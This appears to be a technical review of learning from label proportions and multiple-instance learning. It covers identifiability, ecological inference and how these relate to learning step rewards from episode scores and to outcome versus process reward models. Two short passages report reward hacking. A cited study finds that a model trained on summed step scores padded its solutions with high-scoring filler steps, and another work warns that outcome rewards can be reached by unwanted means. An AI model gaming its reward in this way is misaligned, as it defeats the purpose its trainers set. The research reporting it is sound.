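# Learning from label proportions and multiple-instance learning, and what they show about learning step rewards from episode scores

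## Labels on groups instead of on their members

Learning from label proportions (LLP) and multiple-instance learning (MIL) are branches of machine learning in which the training labels apply to groups of items instead of individual items. A spam filter, for example, would ordinarily learn from messages that are each labelled "spam" or "not spam". In LLP, it gets batches of messages and only the percentage of spam in each batch. In MIL, it gets batches that each have a single yes-or-no label, such as whether the batch contains spam. In both cases, the filter has the text of every message but not the message's own label.

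Programs that learn by acting often get one score for a whole run, such as a game of chess, a robot's attempt at a task or a written solution to a mathematics problem, but they have to learn which moves, motions or lines led to that score. Recovering scores for single steps from scores for whole runs has the same form as LLP and MIL, and researchers in those two fields have spent two to three decades working out when labels on groups are enough to learn about their members.

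### Bags, instances and combination rules

An *instance* is a single item whose label the learner must predict but does not observe. A *bag* is a group of instances with one observed label. The *bag size*, k, is the number of instances in a bag, so m bags of size k hold n = mk instances. The *combination rule* is the function that maps the instance labels in a bag to the bag's label.

This example uses five kinds of item, A to E. A and B are positive, and the other three are negative. Each kind also has a score, which is 3 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C, and −1 for both D and E. A learner who knows none of this receives four bags of three items and sees one of the three labels below on each bag.

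| Bag | Items | Proportion positive | Any-positive label | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, D | 1/3 | positive | 2 |
| 2 | A, B, C | 2/3 | positive | 4 |
| 3 | A, B, E | 2/3 | positive | 3 |
| 4 | C, D, E | 0 | negative | −2 |

The instances in a bag have labels y₁, …, y_k, each 1 for positive or 0 for negative. The proportion is their average, (y₁ + … + y_k)/k. The *any-positive rule*, the standard rule in MIL, takes their maximum, so a bag is positive exactly when at least one of its instances is. The total score is the sum r₁ + … + r_k, where rᵢ is the score of instance i.

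Under the any-positive rule, bags 1, 2 and 3 have the same label, although bag 1 has one positive member and the other two have two each. The negative label on bag 4 means that C, D and E are all negative, whereas the positive label on bag 1 means only that at least one of its members is positive. Proportions distinguish bag 1 from bag 2. Totals distinguish all four bags, but each item's score can be any number, so the learner has more to work out than whether each item is 0 or 1. *Identifiability* is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would uniquely determine the instance labels.

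The example is easier to learn from than real data because item A appears in three of the bags with the same label each time. Real instances seldom repeat exactly, so a learner has to assume some regularity, usually by searching a limited class of models that give similar items similar labels.

Many other combination rules are possible. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the field, mentions photographs of beaches, which must contain both sand and water, and of traffic jams, which must contain more than one car. *Learning from Aggregate Observations* (Zhang, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2020) puts several rules into one probabilistic framework, including labels that give only the difference between instances or their rank.

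### Predicting bags and predicting instances

Someone with labelled bags may want to predict labels for new bags or for single instances, such as one patient or one employee. *On Learning from Label Proportions* (2014) gives two cases where a good estimate for the group is enough. A doctor may want the rate of a disease in a region, and a company may want the share of a department's staff who will leave. The subject here is prediction for single instances.

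A predictor can label bags well and instances badly, or the reverse. Under the any-positive rule, a predictor that calls only A positive labels all four bags in the table correctly, because B never appears without A, but it mislabels B both times B occurs. Carbonneau and colleagues describe a predictor that mislabels 1% of the instances in every negative bag. Its accuracy is 99% on negative instances but zero on negative bags, since one false positive makes the whole bag positive. Their survey of earlier comparisons found that the best method for bags was rarely the best for instances, and that most MIL methods aim to label bags and label instances, if at all, as a by-product. A good score on held-out bags is therefore weak evidence that a predictor labels the instances inside them correctly.

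### Drug molecules, districts and spam

MIL got its name from a problem in chemistry. A drug works by fitting into a pocket of a larger molecule, and a drug molecule can take many shapes as its bonds rotate. A laboratory can find out whether the drug molecule binds, but not which of its shapes fits. *Solving the Multiple-Instance Problem with Axis-Parallel Rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) compares the task to a locksmith's attempt to work out what kind of key opens a certain door. The locksmith is given whole key chains, each with one working key, and may not try the door.

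In their formulation, each molecule m has variants m₁, m₂ and so on, one for each shape. An unknown function g gives 1 for a shape that binds and 0 for a shape that does not. The observed result f(m) is 1 if g gives 1 for at least one variant, and 0 otherwise, which is the any-positive rule. They set out to learn g, but their real data had labels only for whole molecules, based on people smelling the compounds and judging whether they were musky.

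Dietterich and colleagues described a shape by the distances from a central point to the molecule's surface along many rays, and looked for upper and lower limits on those distances that would identify the active shapes. An algorithm that treated every shape of an active molecule as a positive example did very badly. The best algorithm was designed to identify the shapes responsible for the activity. It started from a single shape and widened its limits until they included at least one shape of every active molecule and no shape of any inactive molecule.

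Proport ​labels followed eight years later, in 2005, when Kück and de Freitas published *Learning about individuals from group statistics*. They asked how to learn who votes for a party when only district results are known, such as 73% in one district, 25% in another and 85% in a third. Census samples supply the age, education and income of people in each district, and the district's result serves as the bag label. Kück and de Freitas presented the problem as a more informative relative of MIL, because each group is labeled with a fraction instead of a single bit. They also noted that most published MIL work had focused on classifying groups, while their aim was to classify individuals. Their model treats the reported fraction as a noisy measurement of the true one, which allows for miscounted votes.

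Musicant, Christensen and Olson (2007) encountered a similar problem in mass spectrometry, where each output value in their data was an aggregate over several inputs. They adapted nearest neighbours, neural networks and support vector machines to it, and pointed out that the same methods would suit data aggregated to protect privacy.

Quadrianto, Smola and two co-authors added cases from commerce and e-mail in a 2008 paper, which *Estimating Labels from Label Proportions* (Quadrianto, Smola and colleagues, 2009) expanded. In the e-mail case, one folder holds only spam, and an inbox holds one spam message for every nine good ones. The user labels no messages in the inbox, but the ratio is easy to estimate, and the method learns to sort individual messages from the two folders and the ratio. It assumes that, within each class, messages have the same distribution whichever folder they are in,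 which Quadrianto and colleagues call a crucial assumption. If the spam that reaches the inbox differs in kind from the spam in the spam folder, the inference fails.

### Purchases that advertisers see only as totals

Interest in LLP revived with changes in web advertising, which Applebaum, Dick and colleagues (2025) describe in *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions*. Suppose a person clicks an advertisement on a publisher's site and later buys something on the advertiser's site. To label the click as "led to a purchase", a company has to track the person from one site to the other. Browser makers have restricted such tracking and offer aggregate reports instead. The publisher's side then has a list of clicks, with all their features, and the number of purchases that came from them. The clicks are the instances, and the number of purchases divided by k is the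 proportion.

Systems that bid on advertising space still need a probability for each click, because they price each one separately. In *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the learner's success on individual examples, even though it trains only on bags.

The Apple and Google reporting systems that Busa-Fekete and colleagues cite keep changing. In October 2025, Google announced that it would retire its Attribution Reporting and Private Aggregation tools, which few companies had adopted, and work on a shared web standard (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a working draft of that standard from September, would have browsers send encrypted reports to an aggregation service, which would add them up, mix in random noise and return counts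 of purchases for each group of advertisements. According to Apple's *Using AdAttributionKit to measure app ad performance*, the company's current system instead delays its reports and includes less detail when there are few purchases. Bags can also overlap. In *Statistical Learning from Attribution Sets*, Applebaum, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2026) study purchases that the learner can trace only to a set of candidate clicks, and the same click can be in several sets.

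Both 2025 papers assume that clicks are assigned to bags at random. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, object that advertising platforms group events by fixed categories, and that voters in one region tend to vote alike. In their experiments, methods that assume random bags did worse when the bags were not random. Guarantees for random bags therefore apply to a real campaign only to the extent that its grouping is close to random.

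### Episodes as bags

In reinforcement learning, a program called the *agent* learns by acting. At each step the agent observes a *state*, such as the position on a chessboard, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state. One complete run of H steps is an *episode*, or trajectory. Each step has a *reward*, a number that measures how good the step was, and the sum of the rewards over the episode is the *return*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high average return.

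The usual theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the agent sees the reward of every step. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) gave the agent only the sum at the end of the episode. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) explained how the problem corresponds to MIL in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. The episode is a bag, each pair of state and action is an instance, the unseen reward is the instance label, and the return is the bag label. The combination rule is the sum. Learning step rewards whose sum predicts the observed return is called return decomposition. Bag 1 in the table becomes an episode in which the agent did A, then C, then D, and received a return of 2.

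An episode score can be a sum, an average, or a verdict of success or failure. An average resembles a label proportion, and a verdict resembles an MIL label. The choice between sum and average matters when episodes differ in length. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate computers, combines a score for the whole run with the average of its step scores, so length alone does not raise the reward. The system scores each step, but the training method gives all steps in a run the same credit, so the policy in effect learns from a label on the bag.

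A language model's written solution to a mathematics problem also fits the pattern, with the lines of reasoning as steps and the check of the final answer as the label. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns to predict whether a whole solution is correct, while a *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step. A verifier trained only on final answers has seen only bag labels, though its judgements of single steps may still be useful.

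### Where the correspondence is imperfect

The simplest form of MIL ignores the order of instances in a bag, so A, C, D is the same bag as D, A, C. Order can matter in an episode, because the same step can be worth different amounts at different times. Early and colleagues built a task in which an agent in a treasure zone loses a point per step up to step 50 and gains a point per step afterwards. The state records only the agent's position, so two identical instances can have opposite rewards. Adding the time to the state would fix this particular case.

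Steps also depend on one another, whereas the theory of random bags treats instances as independent draws. Each action helps to produce the next state, so some steps tend to occur together; if an agent always follows C with D, no episode shows what C is worth without D. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (2024) deals with decisions that share one reward per bag, and notes that the agent learns the outcome of each decision before it makes the next one in the same bag. The usual model of a stationary decision process therefore does not hold if the whole bag is treated as a single large action. The worth of a step may also depend on earlier steps. In another task from Early and colleagues, the treasure is worth nothing unless the agent has first picked up a key, and the state does not record the key. They added a hidden memory variable h, which changes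 from step to step, so that the reward depends on state, action and h.

The policy causes a difficulty that the district and spam examples don't have. A spam filter learned from folders will receive much the same mail it trained on, but an agent that trains on learned rewards changes its policy in response to them, and the new policy produces different episodes. If the agent in the example correctly learns that A has the highest score, it will start to choose A at every step. This produces the bag A, A, A, which is not in the table, while bags like the fourth stop appearing. If the agent had overrated C instead, it would have chosen C more often, and its new episodes would have consisted mostly of the item it was most wrong about.

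## Three views of what group labels can teach

Whether an agent overrates a step like C depends on how much it can learn about single steps from its episode scores. Some researchers hold that group labels are enough to learn about the members, as long as the learner has more of these labels. Others hold that a learner can learn only about groups from such labels, so judging members requires labeling them. A third view is that the answer depends on the combination rule, because a learner that assumes the wrong rule will credit or blame the wrong members.

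### Group labels are enough, at a price in data

Busa-Fekete and colleagues, theorists at Google Research and Tel Aviv University, have made this case for label proportions. They aim for low regret, meaning that a predictor trained on bags should do nearly as well on single instances as the best predictor in its class. Comparing two candidate predictors shows why they think this is possible. Adding up a candidate's predicted probabilities for the instances in a bag gives the number of positives it expects there. When the two candidates' expected numbers differ, the reported number tends to be closer to the better candidate's. One bag is weak evidence, because the number of positives also varies by chance, but the evidence adds up over many random bags. The number of examples the learner needs grows roughly in proportion to bag size. They treat this extra data as a tradeoff for privacy, since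 a larger bag hides more about each person in it.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) made the corresponding case for episodes in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They compared outcome supervision, where the data contain only the return, with process supervision, where every step has its own reward. They showed that with outcome supervision the data only need to cover the individual states and actions that the new policy visits, and that the extra data required grows only polynomially with the number of steps. Outcome supervision is usually considered much harder because the learner is thought to need data on whole episodes like those its new policy will produce, and the number of possible episodes grows exponentially with their length. They conclude that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms and not from a lack of information in the labels.

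Learned rewards can be wrong at two steps and still add up to the right return. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie address this problem using the Markov property, which means that what follows a state depends on the state and not on how the agent got there. If the learned rewards are too high on one route into a state and too low on another, no error after the state can cancel both mistakes, because the same continuations follow both routes. Some of the totals will therefore be wrong. An error can go undetected in the totals if it is the same on every route, such as one point too many before the state and one too few after it. But that error also cancels for any new policy that passes through the state, so it does not affect the choice of policy.

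The same group has found limits to this argument. When a language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the state is all the text so far. The last state therefore contains nearly the whole episode, and covering the states is no easier than covering whole episodes. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that gather their own data. They found an efficient method for learning from outcomes under certain conditions, but also constructed a two-step problem where learning from outcomes takes far more data. If the reward function has d dimensions, an agent that sees only outcomes needs a number of episodes exponential in d, whereas one that sees step rewards needs about d²/ε² to get within ε of the best policy.

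### Group labels teach about groups

The classic warning against inferring facts about individuals from group data comes from sociology. In many studies of crime, voting and schooling, researchers had no data on individuals, so they correlated percentages for whole areas and drew conclusions about individuals from the results. Robinson tested this practice in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using the 1930 United States census, which let him calculate both area-level and individual-level correlations for people aged ten and over.

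| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being foreign-born | +0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Being Black | +0.203 | +0.773 | +0.946 |

About 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born. Yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, so a researcher with only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants were more literate. This kind of mistaken inference later became known as the *ecological fallacy*. The usual explanation for the state pattern is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born were more literate. Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian reported in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state data and that the state-level correlation should be −0.46 instead of −0.526, which is still negative.

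Robinson traced the problem to the fact that totals do not determine how two properties combine. New England had 76,000 Black residents in the census table and 244,000 illiterate ones. Those totals are compatible with any number of illiterate Black residents from zero to 76,000, and the census counted 4,000. Robinson also derived an equation for the relation between the correlations, which can take this form:

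r = η_X η_Y r_E + √((1 − η_X²)(1 − η_Y²)) r_W

Here r is the correlation among all individuals, r_E is the correlation between areas, and r_W is the average correlation among individuals within an area. The two η terms measure how strongly each property clusters by area. Area data supply r_E and the η terms but not r_W, so they do not determine r. r and r_E can be equal only if r_W is at least as large as r, which Robinson thought did not happen in practice. He concluded that correlations between areas cannot substitute for correlations between individuals.

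A learner in LLP sees the features of every person, while Robinson's researchers had only percentages. The extra detail doesn't help when there is a single yes-or-no feature, because a list of who is foreign-born in a state contains nothing useful beyond the number of foreign-born people. More features give the learner more information, but the groups are still not random, because people choose where to live.

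Statisticians now take a milder position than Robinson's. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) argue in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* that not every inference from group data is a fallacy. Their example is the 1968 presidential campaign of George Wallace, a segregationist who received almost no Black votes. In South Carolina, Wallace received fewer votes in counties with more Black residents, and extending that trend to an imaginary all-Black county leads to the correct conclusion that few Black voters supported him. In North Carolina, he received more votes in counties with more Black residents, so the same method leads to the absurd conclusion that Black voters favoured him. Since almost none voted for him, white support must have been higher in those counties.

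According to Kuriwaki and McCartan, each group's rate of support may vary from area to area, but after controlling for known differences between areas, it must not vary systematically with an area's composition or size. North Carolina violates this condition. When the two researchers tested the available methods on real elections where the truth was known, all the methods tended to overestimate how far voters divided by race. Group data can therefore be used to learn about individuals, but only under a condition that may hold in one state and not in another.

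For language models, the best-known argument for labelling members directly is in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, all written by a version of GPT-4. They argued that if a solution is correct, an outcome label and a set of step labels both show that every step is right. If it is wrong, the outcome label shows only that it contains a mistake, while the step labels show where the first mistake is. Most of the model's solutions to hard problems contain an error, so labelling another one as wrong adds little information.

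Their process reward model, used to choose among many candidate solutions, picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems. They also trained smaller models on identical solutions, changing only the labels. Models trained on step labels did better than those trained on whole-solution labels at every amount of data. Part of the advantage came from solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which a check of the final answer marks as correct. When a large process reward model labeled the whole solutions instead, the results improved but still fell short of those from step labels, so knowing where the error was also helped.

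This is weaker evidence than it may seem that group labels teach only about groups. Lightman and colleagues judged their models by the final answers of the solutions the models picked, which is a test on bags. They also noted that a little process supervision and a lot of outcome supervision gave similar results, as one would expect if the two differed only in how much data they need. Their other argument, which does not depend on the amount of data, is that rewarding steps people endorse is safer than rewarding outcomes, because a model may learn to get good outcomes by means nobody wanted.

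### The combination rule decides

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) blame the trouble with outcome labels on how most methods turn them into step scores. Some methods add or average the step scores, which gives every step equal credit whether or not it caused the failure. Others have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and score the step by how often the answer is right, so the score also depends on what happens after the step. Jia, Fang and colleagues instead assume that a chain of reasoning is wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong. This is the any-positive rule of MIL, with "wrong" as the positive label.

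An invented example shows how much the rule can matter. Steps P and Q are sound, while R and S each contain an error. P with Q makes a correct solution, and P with R, Q with S, and R with S make wrong ones. Each wrong solution has the label 1, and the correct one has the label 0. Under the any-positive rule, P and Q must be sound because together they make a correct solution, so R and S must be the faulty steps. A learner that assumes each label is the sum of its step scores needs p + q = 0, p + r = 1, q + s = 1 and r + s = 1. The two middle equations make all four scores add up to 2, while the other two make them add up to 1, so no scores fit. Many sets of scores tie for the closest fit, and some of them rate the sound step P as worse than the faulty step R.

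More data would fix part of this. With verdicts on the two remaining pairs, both "wrong", the best-fitting scores are unique, at 1/6 for each sound step and 2/3 for each faulty one. The steps are now in the right order, although their scores are still not 0 and 1.

Using the correct rule was not enough either. Jia, Fang and colleagues treat the solution up to each step as an instance, because an error carries over into everything after it. When they trained a model with a strict maximum, it quickly turned into an outcome reward model, with a meaningful score at the last step and a trivial one everywhere else. This happened because the last instance contains the whole solution, so that instance alone was enough to predict the label. They had to soften the maximum so that every step received some credit, and they acknowledge that their method still performs worse than models trained on human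 step labels.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, make a related argument that a policy should be trained on the score of a solution's worst step rather than the sum of its step scores. If three steps score 0.8, 0.8 and −0.5, their sum is 1.1 and their minimum is −0.5. Two more steps at 0.8 would raise the sum to 2.7 but leave the minimum unchanged, so a policy trained on sums can increase its reward by padding. In their experiments, a model trained on sums learned to write high-scoring "thinking" steps without solving the problem, and training collapsed almost at once. A model trained on the minimum matched training on checked final answers after about 30% as many training steps. The step scores came from a model trained on human step labels, so the result is evidence about how to use step scores, not how to learn them from outcomes.

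### Where the predictions differ

Suppose a verifier trained on final answers, under the assumption that step scores add up, is bad at finding errors. The reasoning of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie implies that the remedy is more solutions or a better algorithm. Lightman and colleagues would pay people to label steps. Jia, Fang and colleagues would keep the same data and change the rule for combining step scores. An experiment that tried each remedy at equal cost could test these three views against each other, provided it measured how well the verifier located errors as well as how well it picked solutions.

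Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved that predictions for single advertising clicks can become reliable given enough random bags of clicks, each with a correct count of purchases. This contradicts the view that group labels teach only about groups, which implies that such predictions should stay unreliable however many bags there are. Those who emphasize the combination rule would accept the result, since a proportion really is an average. Robinson's warning applies to groups that people sort themselves into, and random assignment removes that sorting.

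Voting districts are hard to reconcile with the claim that what group labels can teach depends on the rule for combining individual labels. A district's result is by definition the average of its residents' votes, so the learner has the right rule, but the North Carolina figures are still misleading. The guarantees for random bags also don't apply to voting districts.

### The points in dispute

The disagreement comes down to six questions:

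- Are the instance labels identifiable, or would several different sets of them fit even unlimited data?
- How fast does the cost grow with the size of the bag or the length of the episode? The results above range from proportional to exponential.
- Does the learner know the combination rule? Even the any-positive rule misdescribes a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step, as Jia, Fang and colleagues concede.
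- Which loss should training minimise? Busa-Fekete and colleagues use a bag-level loss, which compares the combined prediction for a bag with the bag's label. The outcome reward model of Lightman and colleagues used an instance-level loss, with the verdict on the whole solution as the target for every token in it.
- How did the instances come to be in the same bag? Random grouping protects against Robinson's error, but it also makes bags resemble one another. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that some earlier LLP methods need bags with different shares of positives and fail on random ones.
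- Does success mean a good policy or a correct score for each step? In a written solution, a reward model can give zero to every step except the last and put the whole verdict there. The step rewards then add up to the right label every time, and a policy trained on them pursues the right goal, but they do not locate a single error.

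## When group labels determine the labels of members

Identifiability comes before the other five questions, because no training method can recover instance labels that even unlimited bag labels leave open.

Whether the four bags in the opening table determine their members' labels depends on the kind of bag label. The bags and their proportions of positives were A, C, D (1/3); A, B, C (2/3); A, B, E (2/3); and C, D, E (0). Suppose the learner sees only these four combinations, however many times. The proportions determine all five labels. C, D and E are negative because their bag has no positives, so the single positive in the first bag must be A, and the two in the second must be A and B. Under the any-positive rule, B could be either positive or negative, because every bag containing B also contains A, which is enough to make the bag positive.

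Totals leave even more undetermined. The true scores of 3, 1, 0, −1 and −1 give totals of 2, 4, 3 and −2. The scores 4, −1, 1, −3 and 0 give the same totals, although they make B look harmful. Both fit because each bag holds two items from A, C and E and one from B and D. Adding 1 to the scores of A, C and E raises every total by 2, and subtracting 2 from the scores of B and D cancels the change. One more bag that broke this pattern, such as A, B, D, would be enough to determine all five scores.

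### Proportions in random bags

In real data, two people with identical recorded features may behave differently, so the learner's target is a probability. Let η(x) be the probability that an instance with features x is positive. Busa-Fekete and colleagues draw every instance independently from one population and put k of them in each bag. An expected total is the sum of its expected parts, so

E[number of positives | x₁, …, x_k] = η(x₁) + … + η(x_k).

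With unlimited data, the learner can find this sum for every possible bag by averaging the reported counts over bags with the same members.

Any function h that gives the same sums as η on all bags must equal η. The difference d(x) = h(x) − η(x) then adds up to zero in every bag. If we replace a single member x of a bag with another instance x′, the result is also a bag that random drawing produces. Since d adds up to zero in both bags, d(x) = d(x′). The difference is therefore the same for every instance, and k equal numbers add up to zero only if each of them is zero.

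The proof needs η to be the same function in every bag, and it needs bags that differ in one member only. When both conditions hold, the size of the disagreement between two functions is easy to calculate. Averaged over random bags, the squared difference between their sums is

kβ + k(k − 1)Δ²,

where β is the average of d² and Δ is the average of d. Under squared loss, β is also the regret of h. The expression is positive whenever the functions differ, even if they predict the same number of positives overall and Δ is zero. Busa-Fekete and colleagues built their method for choosing between two candidate functions around this distinction. If Δ is large, the method compares the total number of positives in all the bags with the total that each candidate predicts. If Δ is small, it compares the candidates bag by bag. How many bags this takes is a question of cost, separate from whether it is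 possible.

The proof applies to probabilities and does not extend to yes-or-no rules. Scott and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Label Proportions*, give an example with one feature x between 0 and 1. Negatives are spread evenly over that range, positives become more common as x rises (their density is 2x), and half of all instances are positive. The best rule calls an instance positive when x is above 0.5, which labels 62.5% of instances positive. A learner that chooses the cut-off to label exactly half of them positive will settle on about 0.62. This raises the error rate only from 37.5% to 38.2%, but more data would not remove the increase. The correct probabilities average one half, but rounding each of them to yes or no raises the average to 62.5%.

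### Bags that all have the same make-up

Suppose every bag holds one circle and one square, and only circles are positive, so the proportion of positives in every bag is 1/2. A learner that labels squares positive and circles negative matches every proportion but mislabels every instance. The swapping argument fails here because replacing the circle with a second square would make a bag that never occurs.

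*On Learning from Label Proportions* describes this failure for any data in which all bags are half positive, and shows how purer bags limit the errors. If a rule reproduces the proportion in every bag exactly, each false positive is offset by a false negative in the same bag. When only 10% of a bag's members have the minority label, at most 10% can be false positives and at most 10% false negatives, so the rule labels at least 80% of the members correctly, and exactly 80% in the worst case.

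The learner can infer more from the individual counts than from their average. Suppose each bag holds one circle and one square, and circles are positive with probability 0.9 and squares with probability 0.1. The average count is one positive per bag, which fits any two probabilities that add up to 1. But both members are positive in 9% of bags, so if the two labels are independent, the product of the probabilities is 0.09. Only 0.9 and 0.1 have that sum and product, so the learner can work out the two probabilities, but not which one belongs to the circles.

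Ma and colleagues train on statistics of this kind for pairs, triples and larger sets of members. They let the grouping depend on the features but assume that, given the features, the labels in a bag are independent and each depends only on its own instance. Under that assumption, they prove that adding higher-order statistics never enlarges the set of best-fitting predictors and never excludes the correct one. They do not prove that the set shrinks to only the correct predictor, and the circles and squares show that it need not.

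Random bags avoid the problem because their make-up varies by chance, but this variation shrinks as bags grow. If half the population is positive, the proportion of positives in a random bag typically differs from one half by about 16 percentage points when the bag size k is 10, but only half a point when k is 10,000.

Scott and Zhang call the problem intractable when all bags have the same expected label proportions, as random bags do, while Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved that learners can succeed on random bags. These results are consistent because the two methods use different information. Scott and Zhang's method relies on differences between the sources of the bags, and treats chance variation as noise. Busa-Fekete and colleagues' method relies on the chance variation in label proportions from bag to bag. Infinitely large random bags would have no such variation, and neither method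 would work on them.

### Bags from different sources

When bags come from sources with different shares of positives, the learner can use the differences between whole bags. Quadrianto and colleagues do this with averages, in what later researchers call the mean-map method. Take two large mail folders, one 80% spam and the other 30% spam, and let the feature be the number of links in a message. Write μ₊ for the average number of links in spam, μ₋ for the average in good mail, and m₁ and m₂ for the averages in the two folders. Then

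m₁ = 0.8μ₊ + 0.2μ₋

m₂ = 0.3μ₊ + 0.7μ₋

The learner can measure m₁ and m₂ without labels. Solving the equations gives μ₊ = 1.4m₁ − 0.4m₂ and μ₋ = 1.6m₂ − 0.6m₁. If the folders average 8.4 and 4.4 links, spam must average 10 links and good mail 2.

Logistic regression and related models can be trained without individual labels, because labels enter the training objective only through the average of each instance's features multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. If a share ρ of the mail is spam, that average is ρμ₊ − (1 − ρ)μ₋, which the learner can compute from the class means μ₊ and μ₋. The rest of the objective depends only on the features. The same pair of equations holds for how often each message occurs, so with unlimited mail the learner could recover the full distribution of messages in each class, and therefore η.

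Quadrianto and colleagues require at least as many bags as classes, and a table of class shares in which no column is a combination of the others. With two classes, this means at least two bags must have different shares. If both folders were 50% spam, the two equations would be the same. If the shares were 51% and 50%, the solution for spam would be 50m₁ − 49m₂, so an error in either average would be multiplied by about 50.

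The equations can give wrong estimates when a class differs from bag to bag. Suppose that spam averages 10 links in the first folder but only 6 in the second, because a filter has already removed the worst of it. Good mail still averages 2 in both. The second folder's average falls to 3.2, and the equations give 10.48 links for spam and 0.08 for good mail. Most of the error is in the estimate for good mail, although good mail is the same in both folders. Two folders would not reveal the mistake, because these two equations have a solution whatever the averages are. A third folder could reveal it, because the three equations would usually conflict.

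Scott and Zhang extended the idea beyond logistic regression. They pair up bags and treat each pair as samples of the two classes in which each class has contaminated the other, a *mutual contamination model*. In the example, the first folder is a sample of spam with 20% contamination and the second is a sample of good mail with 30%. Let ℓ₊ be the loss that a prediction would incur if the message were spam, and ℓ₋ the loss if it were good. The learner treats every message in the first folder as spam and every message in the second as good, but corrects the loss:

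- first folder: 1.4ℓ₊ − 0.6ℓ₋
- second folder: 1.6ℓ₋ − 0.4ℓ₊

Spam makes up 0.8 of the first folder and 0.3 of the second. Its ℓ₊ terms therefore have a total weight of 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1, and its ℓ₋ terms have a total weight of −0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.6 = 0. On average, spam contributes only to the ℓ₊ part of the loss, and the same calculation shows that good mail contributes only to the ℓ₋ part. Minimising the corrected loss minimises the *balanced error*, which is the average of the error on positives and the error on negatives. The members of a bag may depend on one another, but each class must have the same distribution in all bags.

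All the coefficients come from dividing by the gap between the two shares, here 0.5, so pairs with a wide gap are the most useful. Scott and Zhang weight each pair by the square of its gap. In a small bag, the observed share can be far from the source's true share. If two sources have true shares of 45% and 55%, a bag of eight from the first will have a higher observed share than a bag of eight from the second 26% of the time. Scott and Zhang therefore merge small bags into larger ones, and they proved that the method then converges on the best classifier as the number of bags grows, provided that the sources differ.

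Differences between sources do not shrink as bags grow. Scott and Zhang varied the bag size on census records, keeping the total at 8,192 people and drawing each bag's true share of positives uniformly from 0 to 1/2. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a random positive above a random negative. Their method scored 0.873 with bags of 8 and 0.867 with bags of 512, which left only 16 bags. An older method, InvCal, fell from 0.872 to 0.726.

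An experiment in *On Learning from Label Proportions* shows that the number of bags matters less than how much they differ. The task was to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five bags formed by family relationship gave an error of 18.6%, while five formed by race gave 24.0%. Predicting the majority label of each person's group gave about 24% in both cases. The paper attributes the result for race to the groups' very similar feature distributions, which made most of the bags redundant.

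### Voters in areas

Election data put more strain on these assumptions, because the same kind of person may vote differently in different places. Suppose a share X of an area's voters belongs to one group, and a candidate receives a share Y of the vote. If B₁ is the candidate's support in that group and B₂ the support among everyone else, then

Y = X·B₁ + (1 − X)·B₂.

A candidate's vote share in an area is the average of support within a group and support among the other voters, weighted by each group's share of the voters. Statisticians call this the accounting identity. If the group makes up 40% of voters and the candidate gets 50% of the vote, support within the group could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and support among the others anywhere from 17% to 83%. Data from more areas does not by itself narrow these ranges, because each area adds one equation and two unknowns.

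McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, proved when data from all the areas together determine each group's overall rate of support. The first condition is that, among otherwise similar areas, a group's average support must not vary with the area's composition or size. North Carolina violated this condition in the Wallace example. When the condition holds, the expected vote share in similar areas is a straight line in X. The line's value at X = 1 is the group's average support in areas of that type, and its value at X = 0 is everyone else's. Averaging the group's support over types of area, weighted by how many of its members live in each, gives its overall rate.

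A second condition is that X varies enough among areas that are otherwise alike, since a single point does not define a line. If no characteristics are held fixed, the first condition requires white voters in Seattle to have the same preferences on average as white voters in a heavily Republican rural county in Georgia, which McCartan and Kuriwaki consider implausible. Holding more characteristics fixed makes the first condition easier to believe but tends to leave less variation in X.

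Even when both conditions hold, they determine only a group's average support across all areas, which is less than random bags determine. No amount of data gives a consistent estimate of the group's support in one area, because that area supplies only one equation. Under further assumptions, McCartan and Kuriwaki can give a range for that support.

Without assumptions of this kind, the remaining range can be too wide to use. Moon (2024), in *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model*, looked for every pattern of individual results consistent with the published pass rates and demographics of Rhode Island school districts. The possible gaps in pass rates between kinds of student varied very widely. Assuming that pass rates rise or fall consistently with a student's characteristics narrowed the range only slightly. Moon also assumed that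 each kind of student has the same pass rate in every district, which is the counterpart of using one η for all bags. No set of pass rates fitted the data under that assumption, so group data can sometimes rule out an assumption that would make them informative.

### The any-positive rule

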